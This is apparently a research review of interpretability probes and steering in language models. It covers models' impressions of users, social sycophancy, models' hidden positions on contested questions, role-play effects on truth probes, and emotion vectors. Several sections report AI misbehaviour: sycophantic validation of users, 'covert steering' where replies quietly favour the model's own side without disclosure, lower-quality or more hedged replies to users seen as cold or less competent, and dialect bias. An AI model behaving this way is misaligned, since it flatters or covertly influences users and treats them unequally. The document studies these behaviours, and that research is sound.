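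Both methods tended to do better on warmth than on competence, but the gap was wider for the word-counting classifier, whose F1 was nearly 20 per cent higher for warmth. So the activations added less for warmth, which is the more relevant scale for studying liking and disliking. The larger gain on competence is hard to interpret, because some of it could come from spelling and tone. Llama-3.1 (8B) wrote its "caring, unintelligent" user as someone who types "i dont no alot bout computors". A classifier with a 10,000-word vocabulary can't use a rare misspelling, but a language model's activations can reflect that a text is badly spelled.

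Four annotators, all language-technology researchers, compared pairs of messages that differed only in the warmth trait or only in the competence trait. Their choices agreed with the assigned traits at a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 overall, 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that people form roughly the intended impressions, but it doesn't show that the model does. Each label records the instruction used to generate the message, and that instruction is absent when the message is fed back to the model.

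### Asking the model instead

Deas and McKeown's models nearly always gave favourable answers about "me". The figures for warmth, beside those for the author of the same text, were:

| Model | Called "me" warm | Correct about "me" | Called the author warm | Correct about the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 100% | 48% | 21% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 96% | 52% | 53% | 81% |
| OLMo-2 (7B) | 99% | 48% | 68% | 74% |

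About 48 per cent of the messages came from warm traits, so a model that calls everybody warm would be right about 48 per cent of the time. Two of the three models did no better. Competence showed the same problem, with first-person accuracy between 52 and 57 per cent. The smallest model called everyone warm when asked about the user, but only a fifth warm when asked about the author, so its answers depended more on the phrasing of the question than on the message.

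Deas and McKeown suggest that the training that turns a model into an assistant may cause the favourable answers, but their tests on base models, which lack that training, give this only mixed support. The base version of Llama-3.1 (8B) classified 48 per cent of users as warm, but the base versions of the other two models still classified more than 96 per cent as warm.

The warmth probes were right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, which is better than most of the third-person answers. But the comparison favours the probes, because they learned what counts as warm in this dataset from as many as 200,000 labelled messages, while the models were given no examples. Putting a few dozen labelled messages in the prompt would make the comparison fairer.

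### Impressions and the quality of replies

If the model uses the impression that a probe reads, the probe's scores should be related to the model's replies. Deas and McKeown ran their probes on the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations and had a much larger model, Llama-3.1 (405B), rate each reply from 1 to 9. They predicted the ratings from the two probe scores and the lengths of the message and reply.

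Users with higher warmth scores got higher-rated replies in all three models. Going from a warmth score of 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.9 for Llama-3.2 (1B), 2.1 for OLMo-2 and 1.6 for Llama-3.1 (8B). The same change in competence score multiplied the odds by 1.4 to 2.5. Users with lower competence scores also got more hedging, meaning words that express uncertainty or vagueness. The expected number of hedging terms fell by 50 to 69 per cent as the competence score went from 0 to 1, while warmth had no consistent relation to hedging.

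Polite people may ask clearer or easier questions, and the analysis controlled only for message length. If cold users tend to write worse requests, a model that did its best with every request would produce the same correlation. Steering along the warmth direction while keeping the request fixed would help show whether the model gives users worse answers because they seem cold, which would be worrying.

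### What the user wants

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, used steering for a different kind of impression. They studied social sycophancy, in which a model affirms people who ask whether they were in the wrong instead of giving an honest assessment. They suspected that models assume such people want reassurance more than information.

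They first asked models to describe the likely state of mind of "User A", the writer of a prompt. On datasets of personal advice and conflict, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, in 12 to 16 per cent of the answers. They then asked for scores from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, including how much the user wants validation, emotional support or information, and whether the user is right. This is close to Deas and McKeown's third-person question, which may explain why the answers were informative. For the largest models, the scores distinguished users whom human annotators had rated high from those rated low, with an AUC of about 0.72.

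Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these scores from a model's activations, averaged over the prompt. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probes accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in scores on average, and for 91 per cent on emotional support. Their AUC for distinguishing high scores (above 0.7) from low ones (below 0.3) was between 0.81 and 0.85. Cheng and colleagues calculated the AUC within each dataset and averaged the results, so a probe couldn't do well just by detecting which dataset a prompt came from.

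Many of the labels came from a different model, yet the probes on Llama-70B's activations predicted GPT-4o's and Gemini's labels almost as well as they predicted Llama-70B's own. Llama's activations can't contain Gemini's impression of a user, so these probes must be picking up features of the prompt that would lead any capable reader to a similar description. The slightly higher AUC for Llama-70B's own labels (0.85) might reflect something particular to that model, or those labels might be easier to predict.

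The steering results give better evidence that the directions affect the model's replies. Cheng and colleagues steered along each direction at various strengths and had a language model rate the replies for sycophancy. Steering toward "seeking validation" or "seeking emotional support" generally made the replies more validating and less direct. Steering toward a wish for information or practical help made them less validating and slightly more willing to challenge the user's premises. Contrary to their prediction, steering toward "seeking objectivity" made replies more evasive, and Cheng and colleagues dropped that dimension from the group when they summarised the results.

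Cheng and colleagues also steered along directions trained on sycophancy. These reduced sycophancy about as much as the assumption directions did, but cut a standard measure of reply quality by more than half in the worst case, compared with about 10 per cent for the assumption directions. They take this as a sign that the assumptions are an intermediate step towards sycophancy, but acknowledge that the directions may instead capture correlated features of language. A direction for "this person wants comfort" and a direction for "comforting words come next" would both make replies more comforting, so the experiment doesn't show which one they found.

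### Labels from the model's later replies

A third way to get labels is to look at what the model assumes when it answers. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research organisation Transluce, call such an assumption a revealed belief. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks about the exchange rate with the dollar, a reply that gives the rate for the euro reveals an assumption about where the user lives.

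Choi and colleagues wrote system prompts that stated or hinted at attributes of the user in 80 categories, such as how often the user exercises. They paired each prompt with a question whose answer ought to depend on the attribute, such as how many calories to eat. Another model judged which value of the attribute the reply reflected. The researchers kept a pair only if the reply reflected the intended value, and more strongly than it would have without the system prompt. For Llama-3.1 (8B), 78,964 pairs remained, which they used to train a LatentQA decoder that received the activations of the user's question but not those of the system prompt.

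The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had filled in a demographic survey. The decoder identified the user's gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for asking the model. It matched the model's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time, more often than a probe trained on the users' true gender did. Matching the model's belief more often than the truth is the intended result, because the decoder is meant to read the model's impression of the user. On the 70B model, the decoder was right only 47 per cent of the time, but asking the model did far worse, at 26 per cent for an open question and 6 per cent for multiple choice.

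Revealed beliefs also depend on the request used to elicit them. When asked to write a story about the user, Llama almost always made the main character a woman, whatever the conversation had been about. Choi and colleagues found that asking for a Wikipedia-style biography box or an obituary worked better, but only for gender and only on the 8B model.

They also changed the model's internals without changing the text. They found small groups of 8 to 26 neurons that influence whether Llama takes a user to be from France, India or South Korea. As they turned up a group, both the model's answer and the decoder's reading moved toward that country, although the decoder had never been trained on such edits. Because the text stayed the same, reconstructing it can't explain the shift. But turning up the "France" neurons might make the activations look as if the text had mentioned France, in which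 case the decoder would be tracking the concept of France rather than a belief about the user.

### Is the probe reading style?

People asked to write messages that display a trait tend to make the trait obvious. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, argued that an open-source chatbot contains a "user model", and used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from its activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested a classifier that counts short sequences in the text of the same conversations. Its accuracy was 0.92 to 0.98, and the published probes' accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98 was within its margin of error.

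Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the available room for improvement it uses:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score of a text-only baseline built on simple features, and the ceiling is the score a perfect reader of the full input could achieve. If the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.90 closes 80 per cent of the gap when the floor is 0.50, but only 17 per cent when the floor is 0.88. In Chen and colleagues' data, there was almost no gap to close, because the role-played conversations were written to reveal the attributes. Garg concludes that the probe scores can neither establish nor rule out a user model. The same concern applies to Deas and McKeown's messages, where the only text-only baseline was fairly weak.

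A probe trained on obvious cues may also fail on ordinary conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) put an explicit cue about the user before an ordinary task and trained probes on the activations. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. Holmov and colleagues labelled the natural conversations with the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user instead of planted cues, so part of the drop could come from cases where the two would have disagreed. Deas and McKeown used messages that are less explicit than a planted cue, but they never tested their probes against labelled impressions of real users.

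They ran the probes on pairs of texts with the same content, one in African American Language, a variety of English associated with many African Americans, and the other in White Mainstream English. The probes rated the African American Language versions as much less competent (t = −24.8) and slightly less warm (t = −3.9). Since the content was the same, the difference must come from the way the texts were written.

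Deas and McKeown interpret this as the models forming a negative impression of such writers, in line with earlier findings of bias against the dialect. The probe may also have overgeneralised. The "incompetent" users in its training data used more informal and online language, such as "gonna" and "aight", which shares features with African American Language. A probe that learned to associate informality with incompetence would rate the writer of any informal text as less competent. The models wrote the training messages, so the association still came from them, which is troubling in itself. But researchers would have to look at the models' replies to show that it affects how they treat real users.

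### From a cold user to a cold model

Even if a probe detects that the model represents a user as cold, that doesn't show that the model is cold toward the user. A nurse can find a patient rude and take extra care for that reason. The probe also doesn't show that the model disagrees with the user, which Pradhan and colleagues probed separately, using labels from the model's own forced choices.

The closest evidence of a link comes from Holmov and colleagues, whose attributes included whether the user is hostile. The directions for hostile, malicious, sceptical and error-intolerant users were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. When the researchers edited the user's inferred intent, the model refused the same requests at a different rate. So what a model represents about a user can affect how it treats that user, though refusing a suspected bad actor is caution and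 needn't involve ill will. The overlap between the four directions may also come from the data, because about half of the conversations were adversarial prompts from a separate collection. If most of the users the model classed as hostile, malicious or sceptical came from that collection, the directions would all partly measure the difference between the two sources.

To test whether a model that represents a user as cold also has a cold attitude toward that user, researchers could have the rude budget user and a polite one send the same neutral follow-up request. Raters who see only that request and the reply would score the reply for care, friendliness and how far it gives the user the benefit of the doubt. If so, the probe's score for the user's warmth should predict those ratings better than a reader who sees only the text of the conversation can. Steering the model to perceive less warmth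 in the user should also make the replies worse, while steering by the same amount in a random direction should not.

Even then, the steering might work by making the model's own language colder rather than by changing its impression of the user. Researchers could check this by building a second direction from warm and cold text that the model writes, much as Geng and colleagues did for characters, and comparing the two. If the directions were nearly identical, a high "cold" score could mean either that the user is cold or that the model is about to reply coldly. Researchers could also have the polite user quote a rude message from someone else. A disposition toward the rude person should not make the model less helpful to the user who quoted them.

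## Probes checked against the model's own choices on contested questions

Researchers can make a model take a side on a question, use its choice as a label, and look for that label in the activations from a different conversation. They can't get a label this way for a model's impression of a user, which they can't observe directly. Pradhan and colleagues used contested questions, which have no correct answer that a probe could detect instead of the model's choice. One model's political advice almost always followed the user, but a probe could still identify which side the model itself had chosen.

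### From a forced choice to two scores

The 220 questions cover public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software engineering (50 each), plus 20 on how far to rely on AI. Each has two opposing one-sentence answers. Pradhan and colleagues determined a model's position by showing it both answers and asking which side it would take if it had to choose. They asked each question six times and dropped the few cases where the choices split evenly.

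They then raised the same question in new conversations, so that the forced choice couldn't influence the replies. In the advocacy framing, the user asks for the strongest argument for one of the two answers. In the hypothetical framing, the user says that someone has asked them the question and that they lean toward one answer, then asks for help thinking it through. In the advice framing, the user makes the same request about a decision of their own, such as whether to stand up now that their plane has landed.

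Every request came in two versions, one for each answer. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to which answer it supported, and the researchers set the signs so that positive scores favour the model's own side. Let $s_{\text{with}}$ be the score when the user leans toward the model's side and $s_{\text{against}}$ the score when the user leans the other way. The two measures are

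$$m = \frac{s_{\text{with}} + s_{\text{against}}}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{against}}}{2}$$

Own influence, $m$, measures how far the replies favour the model's side whatever the user thinks. Ask influence, $d$, measures how far they follow the user.

When forced to choose, Claude Sonnet 5 said that it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. Its reply to a user who agreed scored +1.5, and its reply to a user who disagreed scored +2.0, so $m$ is 1.75 and $d$ is −0.25. Both replies favoured the model's side, and the reply to the user who disagreed favoured it slightly more. A model that fully supported whatever the user thought would score +4 and −4, giving an $m$ of 0 and a $d$ of 4. Grok 4.6 rejected the large-scale cancellation of student debt in the strongest terms to both users, so both replies scored +4, giving an $m$ of 4 and a $d$ of 0.

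In the advocacy framing, all six models argued for either side on request. Average ask influence was 3.87 and own influence was near zero. The models differed much more in the hypothetical framing, as their averages on the policy questions show:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Strength of forced choice (0 to 4) | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
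| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse give advice that looks almost the same, since both usually decline to reach a verdict. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4 per cent, a difference that readers couldn't detect from the advice alone.

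The influence of the models' own views was also lowest on policy questions. It was more than four times as high on the moral dilemmas, so a test limited to politics would miss most of the effect.

### Finding the position in a compliant model

Pradhan and colleagues could probe only Ministral, Qwen and Muse, the three models with public weights. They labelled each prompt by whether the answer it favoured matched the model's forced choice. They fitted a logistic regression at every layer, using the activations at the end of that answer and at the point where the reply begins. They kept both versions of each question together in either the training or the test data.

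On the policy questions, the probe identified Ministral's own side with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53. Ministral's replies to these questions mostly supported whatever the user thought, so the probe can't simply have been detecting which side the reply was about to take. The probes for what a user wants lack this advantage, because they could have been picking up the tone of the coming reply.

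A probe fitted in one framing also worked in the other two, and the directions fitted in different framings were similar. Probes also worked on topics they hadn't been trained on, although the directions fitted on different topics differed. Probes can work across topics despite this difference because quite different directions can classify the same messages correctly, as two did with the four rude and polite messages in the toy example. If agreement affects the activations in several ways at once, each topic's probe can rely on a different mixture of those effects and still do fairly well on other topics.

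Pradhan and colleagues checked that the probe worked whichever of the two answers the model had picked, so it wasn't just detecting a difference between the two sets of answers. But they didn't compare it with a text-only baseline. A language model that read the question and the user's view might often guess which side a typical chatbot would take, because chatbots tend to favour the more cautious or conventional answer. Questions on which Ministral and Qwen chose opposite sides would make a good test, since the same text would have opposite labels. If the probe on Ministral's activations matched Ministral's choices on those questions and not Qwen's, guessing from the text couldn't explain the result.

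*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar study that did include a text baseline. The researchers repeatedly had models choose between two tasks, used the choices to score how much the model favoured each task, and trained a linear probe to predict that score from the activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. Both probes did better than one trained on the output of a separate text-reading model, and the gap was wider for topics that were absent from the training data. This suggests that activations can contain information about a model's own choices that can't be predicted from the wording alone. But the study measured preferences between tasks rather than positions on contested questions such as student debt, and the separate model may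 simply have been worse at extracting information from the text.

### Steering against the model's own side

To find out whether the position affects the replies, Pradhan and colleagues built a difference-of-means direction, from conversations where the model disagreed with the request to conversations where it agreed. At two layers, and at every token of the prompt and reply, they changed the activations by

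$$\tilde{h} = h - y\,k\,\Delta\,\hat{d}$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $\Delta$ is the distance along it between the average agreeing and disagreeing activations. The label $y$ is +1 if the model agrees with the request and −1 if it disagrees, so the push is always against the model's own view. The strength $k$ was 3 at the full dose and 1.5 at the half dose.

Suppose the average disagreeing activation sits at 0 along the direction and the average agreeing one at 1. At a single layer, the full dose moves a disagreeing case from 0 to 3, well beyond ordinary agreement, and the half dose moves it to 1.5. So it is unsurprising that strong steering could reverse replies instead of just making them neutral. In the hypothetical framing, Qwen's average score went from +1.29, in favour of its own side, to −1.76. Ministral's replies also reversed, but replies from Muse,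 which had the least accurate probe, barely changed. The half dose gave intermediate results for all three models.

Steering with a random vector of the same strength had little effect, apart from a small shift the other way in Qwen. When the researchers steered only the conversations in which the model disagreed with the user, its replies to the moral questions became more compliant.

At the full dose, about half of Ministral's steered replies were garbled, and Pradhan and colleagues excluded them. If some kinds of question were more likely to produce garbled replies, the remaining replies may not be representative. The half dose is better evidence for this model, because 96 per cent of the replies were usable and the scores moved in the same direction.

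Steering can fail in a model even when the probe is accurate. Gilg and colleagues added their preference direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. In Gemma, moving from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive raised the chance of choosing the steered task from about 1 to 99 per cent. In Qwen-3.5-122B, where the probe was more accurate, the same method produced no comparable effect.

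Pradhan and colleagues also deleted the direction by setting each activation's component along $\hat{d}$ to zero, but the replies didn't change. They suggest that the model stores the same information in several places, so later layers can recover it from elsewhere. That is plausible, but the model may instead make little use of this direction in ordinary conversation. They had chosen the two layers because deleting the direction there made agreement hardest to read from later layers. Since the replies still didn't change, the model can't depend much on this particular direction. The steering result shows that changing activations along the direction can control the advice, but not whether the model normally uses the direction to arrive at that advice.

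### A signal that is present but unused

The researchers repeated the steering in the advocacy framing, asking the models to argue against their own side. The models still argued the requested side at almost full strength. On a scale with a maximum of 4, own influence went from 0.07 to 0.05 in Ministral, from 0.13 to 0.12 in Muse and from 0.03 to 0.50 in Qwen. The probe worked in this framing too, so the activations contained the model's agreement or disagreement, but that agreement or disagreement had almost no effect on the reply.

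The two scores show how that can happen. Let $a$ be +1 when the model agrees with the user's side and −1 when it disagrees. Rearranging the definitions of $m$ and $d$ gives

$$\text{support for the user's side} = d + m\,a$$

So $m$ is the weight a framing gives to the model's agreement. For Grok on policy questions in the hypothetical framing, $d$ is 1.41 and $m$ is 1.52. A user who shares its view gets support of 2.93, and a user who doesn't gets −0.11, or almost none. In the advocacy framing, $m$ is close to 0, so the reply is about the same whether $a$ is +1 or −1. The equation only describes the replies, but a network could easily work this way. Later layers combine many signals, and they can learn to let disagreement affect the reply when the user wants guidance but not when the user asks for a one-sided argument. Pradhan and colleagues call this an output policy and argue that developers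 set it in training, intentionally or not.

The advocacy experiment supports this account less than it first appears to. The steering pushed the model toward agreeing with a request it was already carrying out at nearly full strength, so the scores had almost no room to rise. Steering strongly toward disagreement would be more informative. If the arguments still stayed intact, that would be good evidence that the signal doesn't affect what the model writes on request.

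### What users learn about the model's position

Two language models, which were not told which side the user had taken, also judged whether each reply presented a view as the model's own. They classed 8 per cent of replies in the hypothetical framing and 15 per cent in the advice framing as doing so. The figure for advocacy was 99 per cent, but that prompt instructed the model to write in the first person as someone who held the view, so the result shows only that the judges could recognise a stated opinion.

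Disclosure varied most between models in one-sided replies that criticised the user's side. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view of its own in 42 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Terra in 9 per cent, Grok in 1 per cent and Muse in none. Pradhan and colleagues describe one-sided replies without disclosure as covert steering. The term fits Grok's replies on student debt less well than some others. Every one began with "No." and went on to reject cancellation. The judges counted these replies as undisclosed because Grok never called its position an opinion, but few users would have doubted what that position was. The term fits better when a reply offers to test the user's view and then quietly favours the other side, which is much harder to notice.

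### Political directions that describe someone else

Earlier work had found political directions using labels from outside the model. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three models to write statements as each of 552 American politicians. The researchers trained probes on individual attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention mechanism, to predict each politician's position on a liberal-to-conservative scale that political scientists calculate from voting records. Predictions from the best heads had rank correlations of about 0.85 with the real scores, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores.

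Kim and colleagues checked whether the models might have just memorised where each politician stands, since the prompts contained little more than a name. They applied the same probes, without retraining, to statements in the voice of 400 news outlets, and the predictions still correlated with ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. Steering along the probes' directions also moved essays on subjects such as abortion and immigration to the left or right, which is hard to explain by memorised positions of politicians.

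These probes follow the voice the model is writing in. A model that can write as any politician needs to represent the politics of all of them. When a model wrote a balanced essay on immigration, the probe's reading was liberal during the arguments for immigration and conservative during the arguments against it. That makes the probes useful for monitoring slant, but they don't show which side the model would choose.

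In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to predict the author's party in a dataset of 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The probe's AUC was 0.945, while a simple difference of means reached only 0.715. The model's own answers named the right party 64 per cent of the time. Tam takes the gap between the probe and these answers as a sign that the model encodes more than it reports, but as with the warmth probes, only the probe was trained on labelled examples. Politicians' tweets are also full of partisan names and slogans, which a word-counting classifier could pick up.

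Removing Tam's direction made some completions neutral but left others with a clear political lean, so removal was no more reliable here than it was for Pradhan and colleagues. Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, and a single direction would capture only one of them. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues warn that a single left–right axis can mix up different political concepts, and they probe several dimensions instead.

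### Does a model in character believe what it says?

If a probe can track the voice a model adopts, we need to know whose position the model's forced choices reflect. Pradhan and colleagues told every model "You are a helpful assistant", so they measured the position of a model in that role. Several 2026 studies looked at what happens inside a model when it plays a different role, mostly with probes that separate true statements from false ones.

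Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They collected statements that are false today but that the character would have believed, and measured how far playing the character moved them on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. They also challenged the model on such claims, and tested whether it relied on them when it answered related questions. They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

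| Training | Rise on the truth scale | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Fuller character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompting the model to play the character also changed what it said far more than it changed the truth readings. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play is shallow, and that emergent misalignment changes what the model treats as true. The last row of the table isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it used different false statements, and the largest shifts came from denials and endorsements of historical atrocities. The table also shows that behaviour and probe readings don't always match. Models with the fuller character training defended their claims slightly more often than the misaligned ones, even though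 their truth readings had moved less than half as far.

Other experiments found much larger shifts from the conversation alone. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed a conversation in which a model talks about the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, wrong answers to questions about chakras scored as more factual than the right ones, while readings for basic science facts hardly changed. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the readings changed back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues think this reflects the role the model is playing at that moment rather than a change in its knowledge. In some cases, steering along the same direction had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

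A one-sentence political instruction can produce similar shifts. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The probes generally remained accurate on ordinary statements. But for moral stances popular with conservatives, such as those on gun ownership, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across probes from 3 to 21 per cent under the liberal persona and from 67 to 97 per cent under the conservative one.

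The idea that role-play changes readings on contested claims but not on settled facts explains only some of these results. It fits the political personas, but the readings also reversed on the chakra questions, which had factual answers. The more important difference may be that the chakra conversation was long and the model had already committed itself to strange claims in it, which a prompt to play Darwin doesn't require, though nobody has tested the two set-ups side by side.

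The political personas are the closest evidence for how a probe trained on forced choices would behave, and they suggest that its readings would change with the role. Gilg and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the readings would still match the model's choices. They trained their probe on the ordinary assistant and applied it to a model playing an evil character. The preferences of the assistant and the character were weakly negatively correlated (r = −0.15), but the probe's readings still had a weak positive correlation with the character's choices (r = 0.24). In Gemma, the probe rated harmless replies above harmful ones for the assistant and did the reverse for the evil character. The text-reading model didn't show this reversal. The probe's ratings didn't reverse in Qwen either, and the probe barely transferred between Qwen's usual assistant and a version fine-tuned to be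 a sadist.

Pradhan and colleagues raise a related worry, that their probe might be detecting how assistant-like a prompt is rather than whether the model agrees with it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default character of chatbots to a single direction in activation space, and finds that models can drift along it during a conversation. A prompt that favours the side a model chose as an assistant also contains an opinion typical of that assistant, so the probe could be responding to either. To separate the two, researchers could give Ministral a political persona, repeat the forced choices, and apply the original probe to the questions on which the model's answer changed. If the probe detects agreement, its output should match the new choices.

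The choices may also be less stable than the word "position" implies. Pradhan and colleagues used one English wording for each framing, and repeating the same prompt six times doesn't test whether a different wording would change the choice. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting could shift models' stances on some political issues but not on others. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language was used in the prompt. If a model's choice depends on the language of the question, a probe trained on English prompts may detect only the answer the model gives in English.

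### Agreeing with a request and liking a person

None of these probes was designed to detect a model's attitude toward the user. In the experiments on contested questions, the users had almost no personality and differed only in which answer they favoured. Each question appeared once with a user favouring each answer. Training on those labels therefore could not teach a probe to detect whether the model liked or disliked a user.

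Such a probe could still help researchers study dislike by letting them account for disagreement. Suppose a rude user and a polite user both favour Kubernetes, a system for running software, and the model would have picked something simpler. If only disagreement affected the model's response, both users should get the same amount of criticism. If the rude user got more, and then got worse help with a question on which the model agreed with both users, disagreement couldn't be the reason. The rude wording could still explain the difference, so both users would also need to send the same neutral follow-up request.

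## Emotion vectors tracked through conversations

A model can disagree with a user warmly, coldly or with no emotional tone, and a probe for agreement doesn't distinguish these cases. To detect warmth or hostility, researchers need to find a direction for each emotion and track it through a conversation to see when it becomes active and which speaker it concerns. Sofroniew and colleagues did this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their study is probably the probing work most directly relevant to attitudes toward users. They found emotion vectors that influence what Claude writes and chooses. But these vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the next few words, and an attitude toward a user would have to last longer.

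### Building 171 vectors from stories

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a towed car or a neighbour who wants a fence, for a total of 205,200. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion in other ways, such as through behaviour, body language and dialogue.

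They then ran the stories back through Claude and averaged each story's residual-stream activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear. Let $\bar{h}_e$ be the average over all the stories about emotion $e$. The raw vector for that emotion is

$$u_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171}\bar{h}_j$$

Subtracting the average over all the emotions, called centring, removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. It also means that the "angry" vector contrasts anger with other emotions, not with the absence of emotion.

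The raw vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To remove these, Sofroniew and colleagues generated unemotional conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and applied principal component analysis to the activations. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept enough directions $p_1, \dots, p_K$, each of length 1, to account for half of the variance, and removed each emotion vector's component along them:

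$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K}(u_e \cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

In the toy model with rude and polite messages, the difference of means was (3, 1), and the messages within each class varied along a diagonal unrelated to rudeness. If neutral messages vary along the same diagonal, $p_1$ is (1, 1) scaled to length 1. The component of (3, 1) along $p_1$ is (2, 2), and removing it leaves (1, −1), the direction that separated the two classes more cleanly. The same step would remove useful signal if neutral text varied along a direction that also represents an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings were the same with the raw vectors, so the cleaning doesn't seem to have created them.

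### Do the vectors follow meaning or wording?

Sofroniew and colleagues first ran the vectors over a large collection of public documents and chats, and found that each was most active on passages with the matching emotion. They also multiplied the vectors by the matrix that turns Claude's final activations into scores for the next token. The "desperate" vector raised the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "angry" vector raised those of "rage" and "fury".

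A harder check used twelve messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has died, and in another, a colleague has won a promotion with the user's work. At the last token before the reply, the vector for the intended emotion generally stood out. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, including the one from the user angry at a colleague. This makes more sense if the vector reflects the model preparing a sympathetic reply than if it reflects the users' emotions.

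In the most convincing check, Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, even on the user's cheerful words. An emotion vector's activity on a user's message can therefore reflect how dangerous the situation is, regardless of the user's mood.

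The stories alone would have been weaker evidence. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a test on similar stories using static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging these vectors over a story separated each of twelve emotions from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics. This method identified the right emotion 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. A story that never uses the word "angry" can still mention clenched fists and slammed doors, so success on such stories is no evidence that a model has a richer concept of anger than a list of associated words would provide.

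Static word vectors can't explain the painkiller result, because the digit 8 has the same vector in a dose as in a house number. They also can't explain why, when a user wrote about *not* feeling an emotion, the emotion vector responded to the emotion word in the early layers but fell almost to zero by the late layers. These checks show that the emotion vectors reflect the meaning of the text in context, but not that the activations contain anything beyond the text, since any reader who knows about Tylenol would also be alarmed by 8,000 milligrams.

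### Replications in open models

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the 171 vectors with one another. The vectors varied most along a direction running roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, a dimension psychologists call valence. The next direction ran roughly from low arousal (serene) to high arousal (outraged). For 45 of the emotions, positions along these two directions correlated with human ratings at 0.81 and 0.66, respectively.

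Two groups have looked for the same structure in models with public weights. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated another 205,200 stories with Claude and followed the published method closely on a version of Gemma 2 27B without assistant training. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used two smaller models and only nine stories per emotion. The table shows their best figures from any layer, for stories written by Gemma.

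| Study | Model | Valence (r) | Arousal (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |

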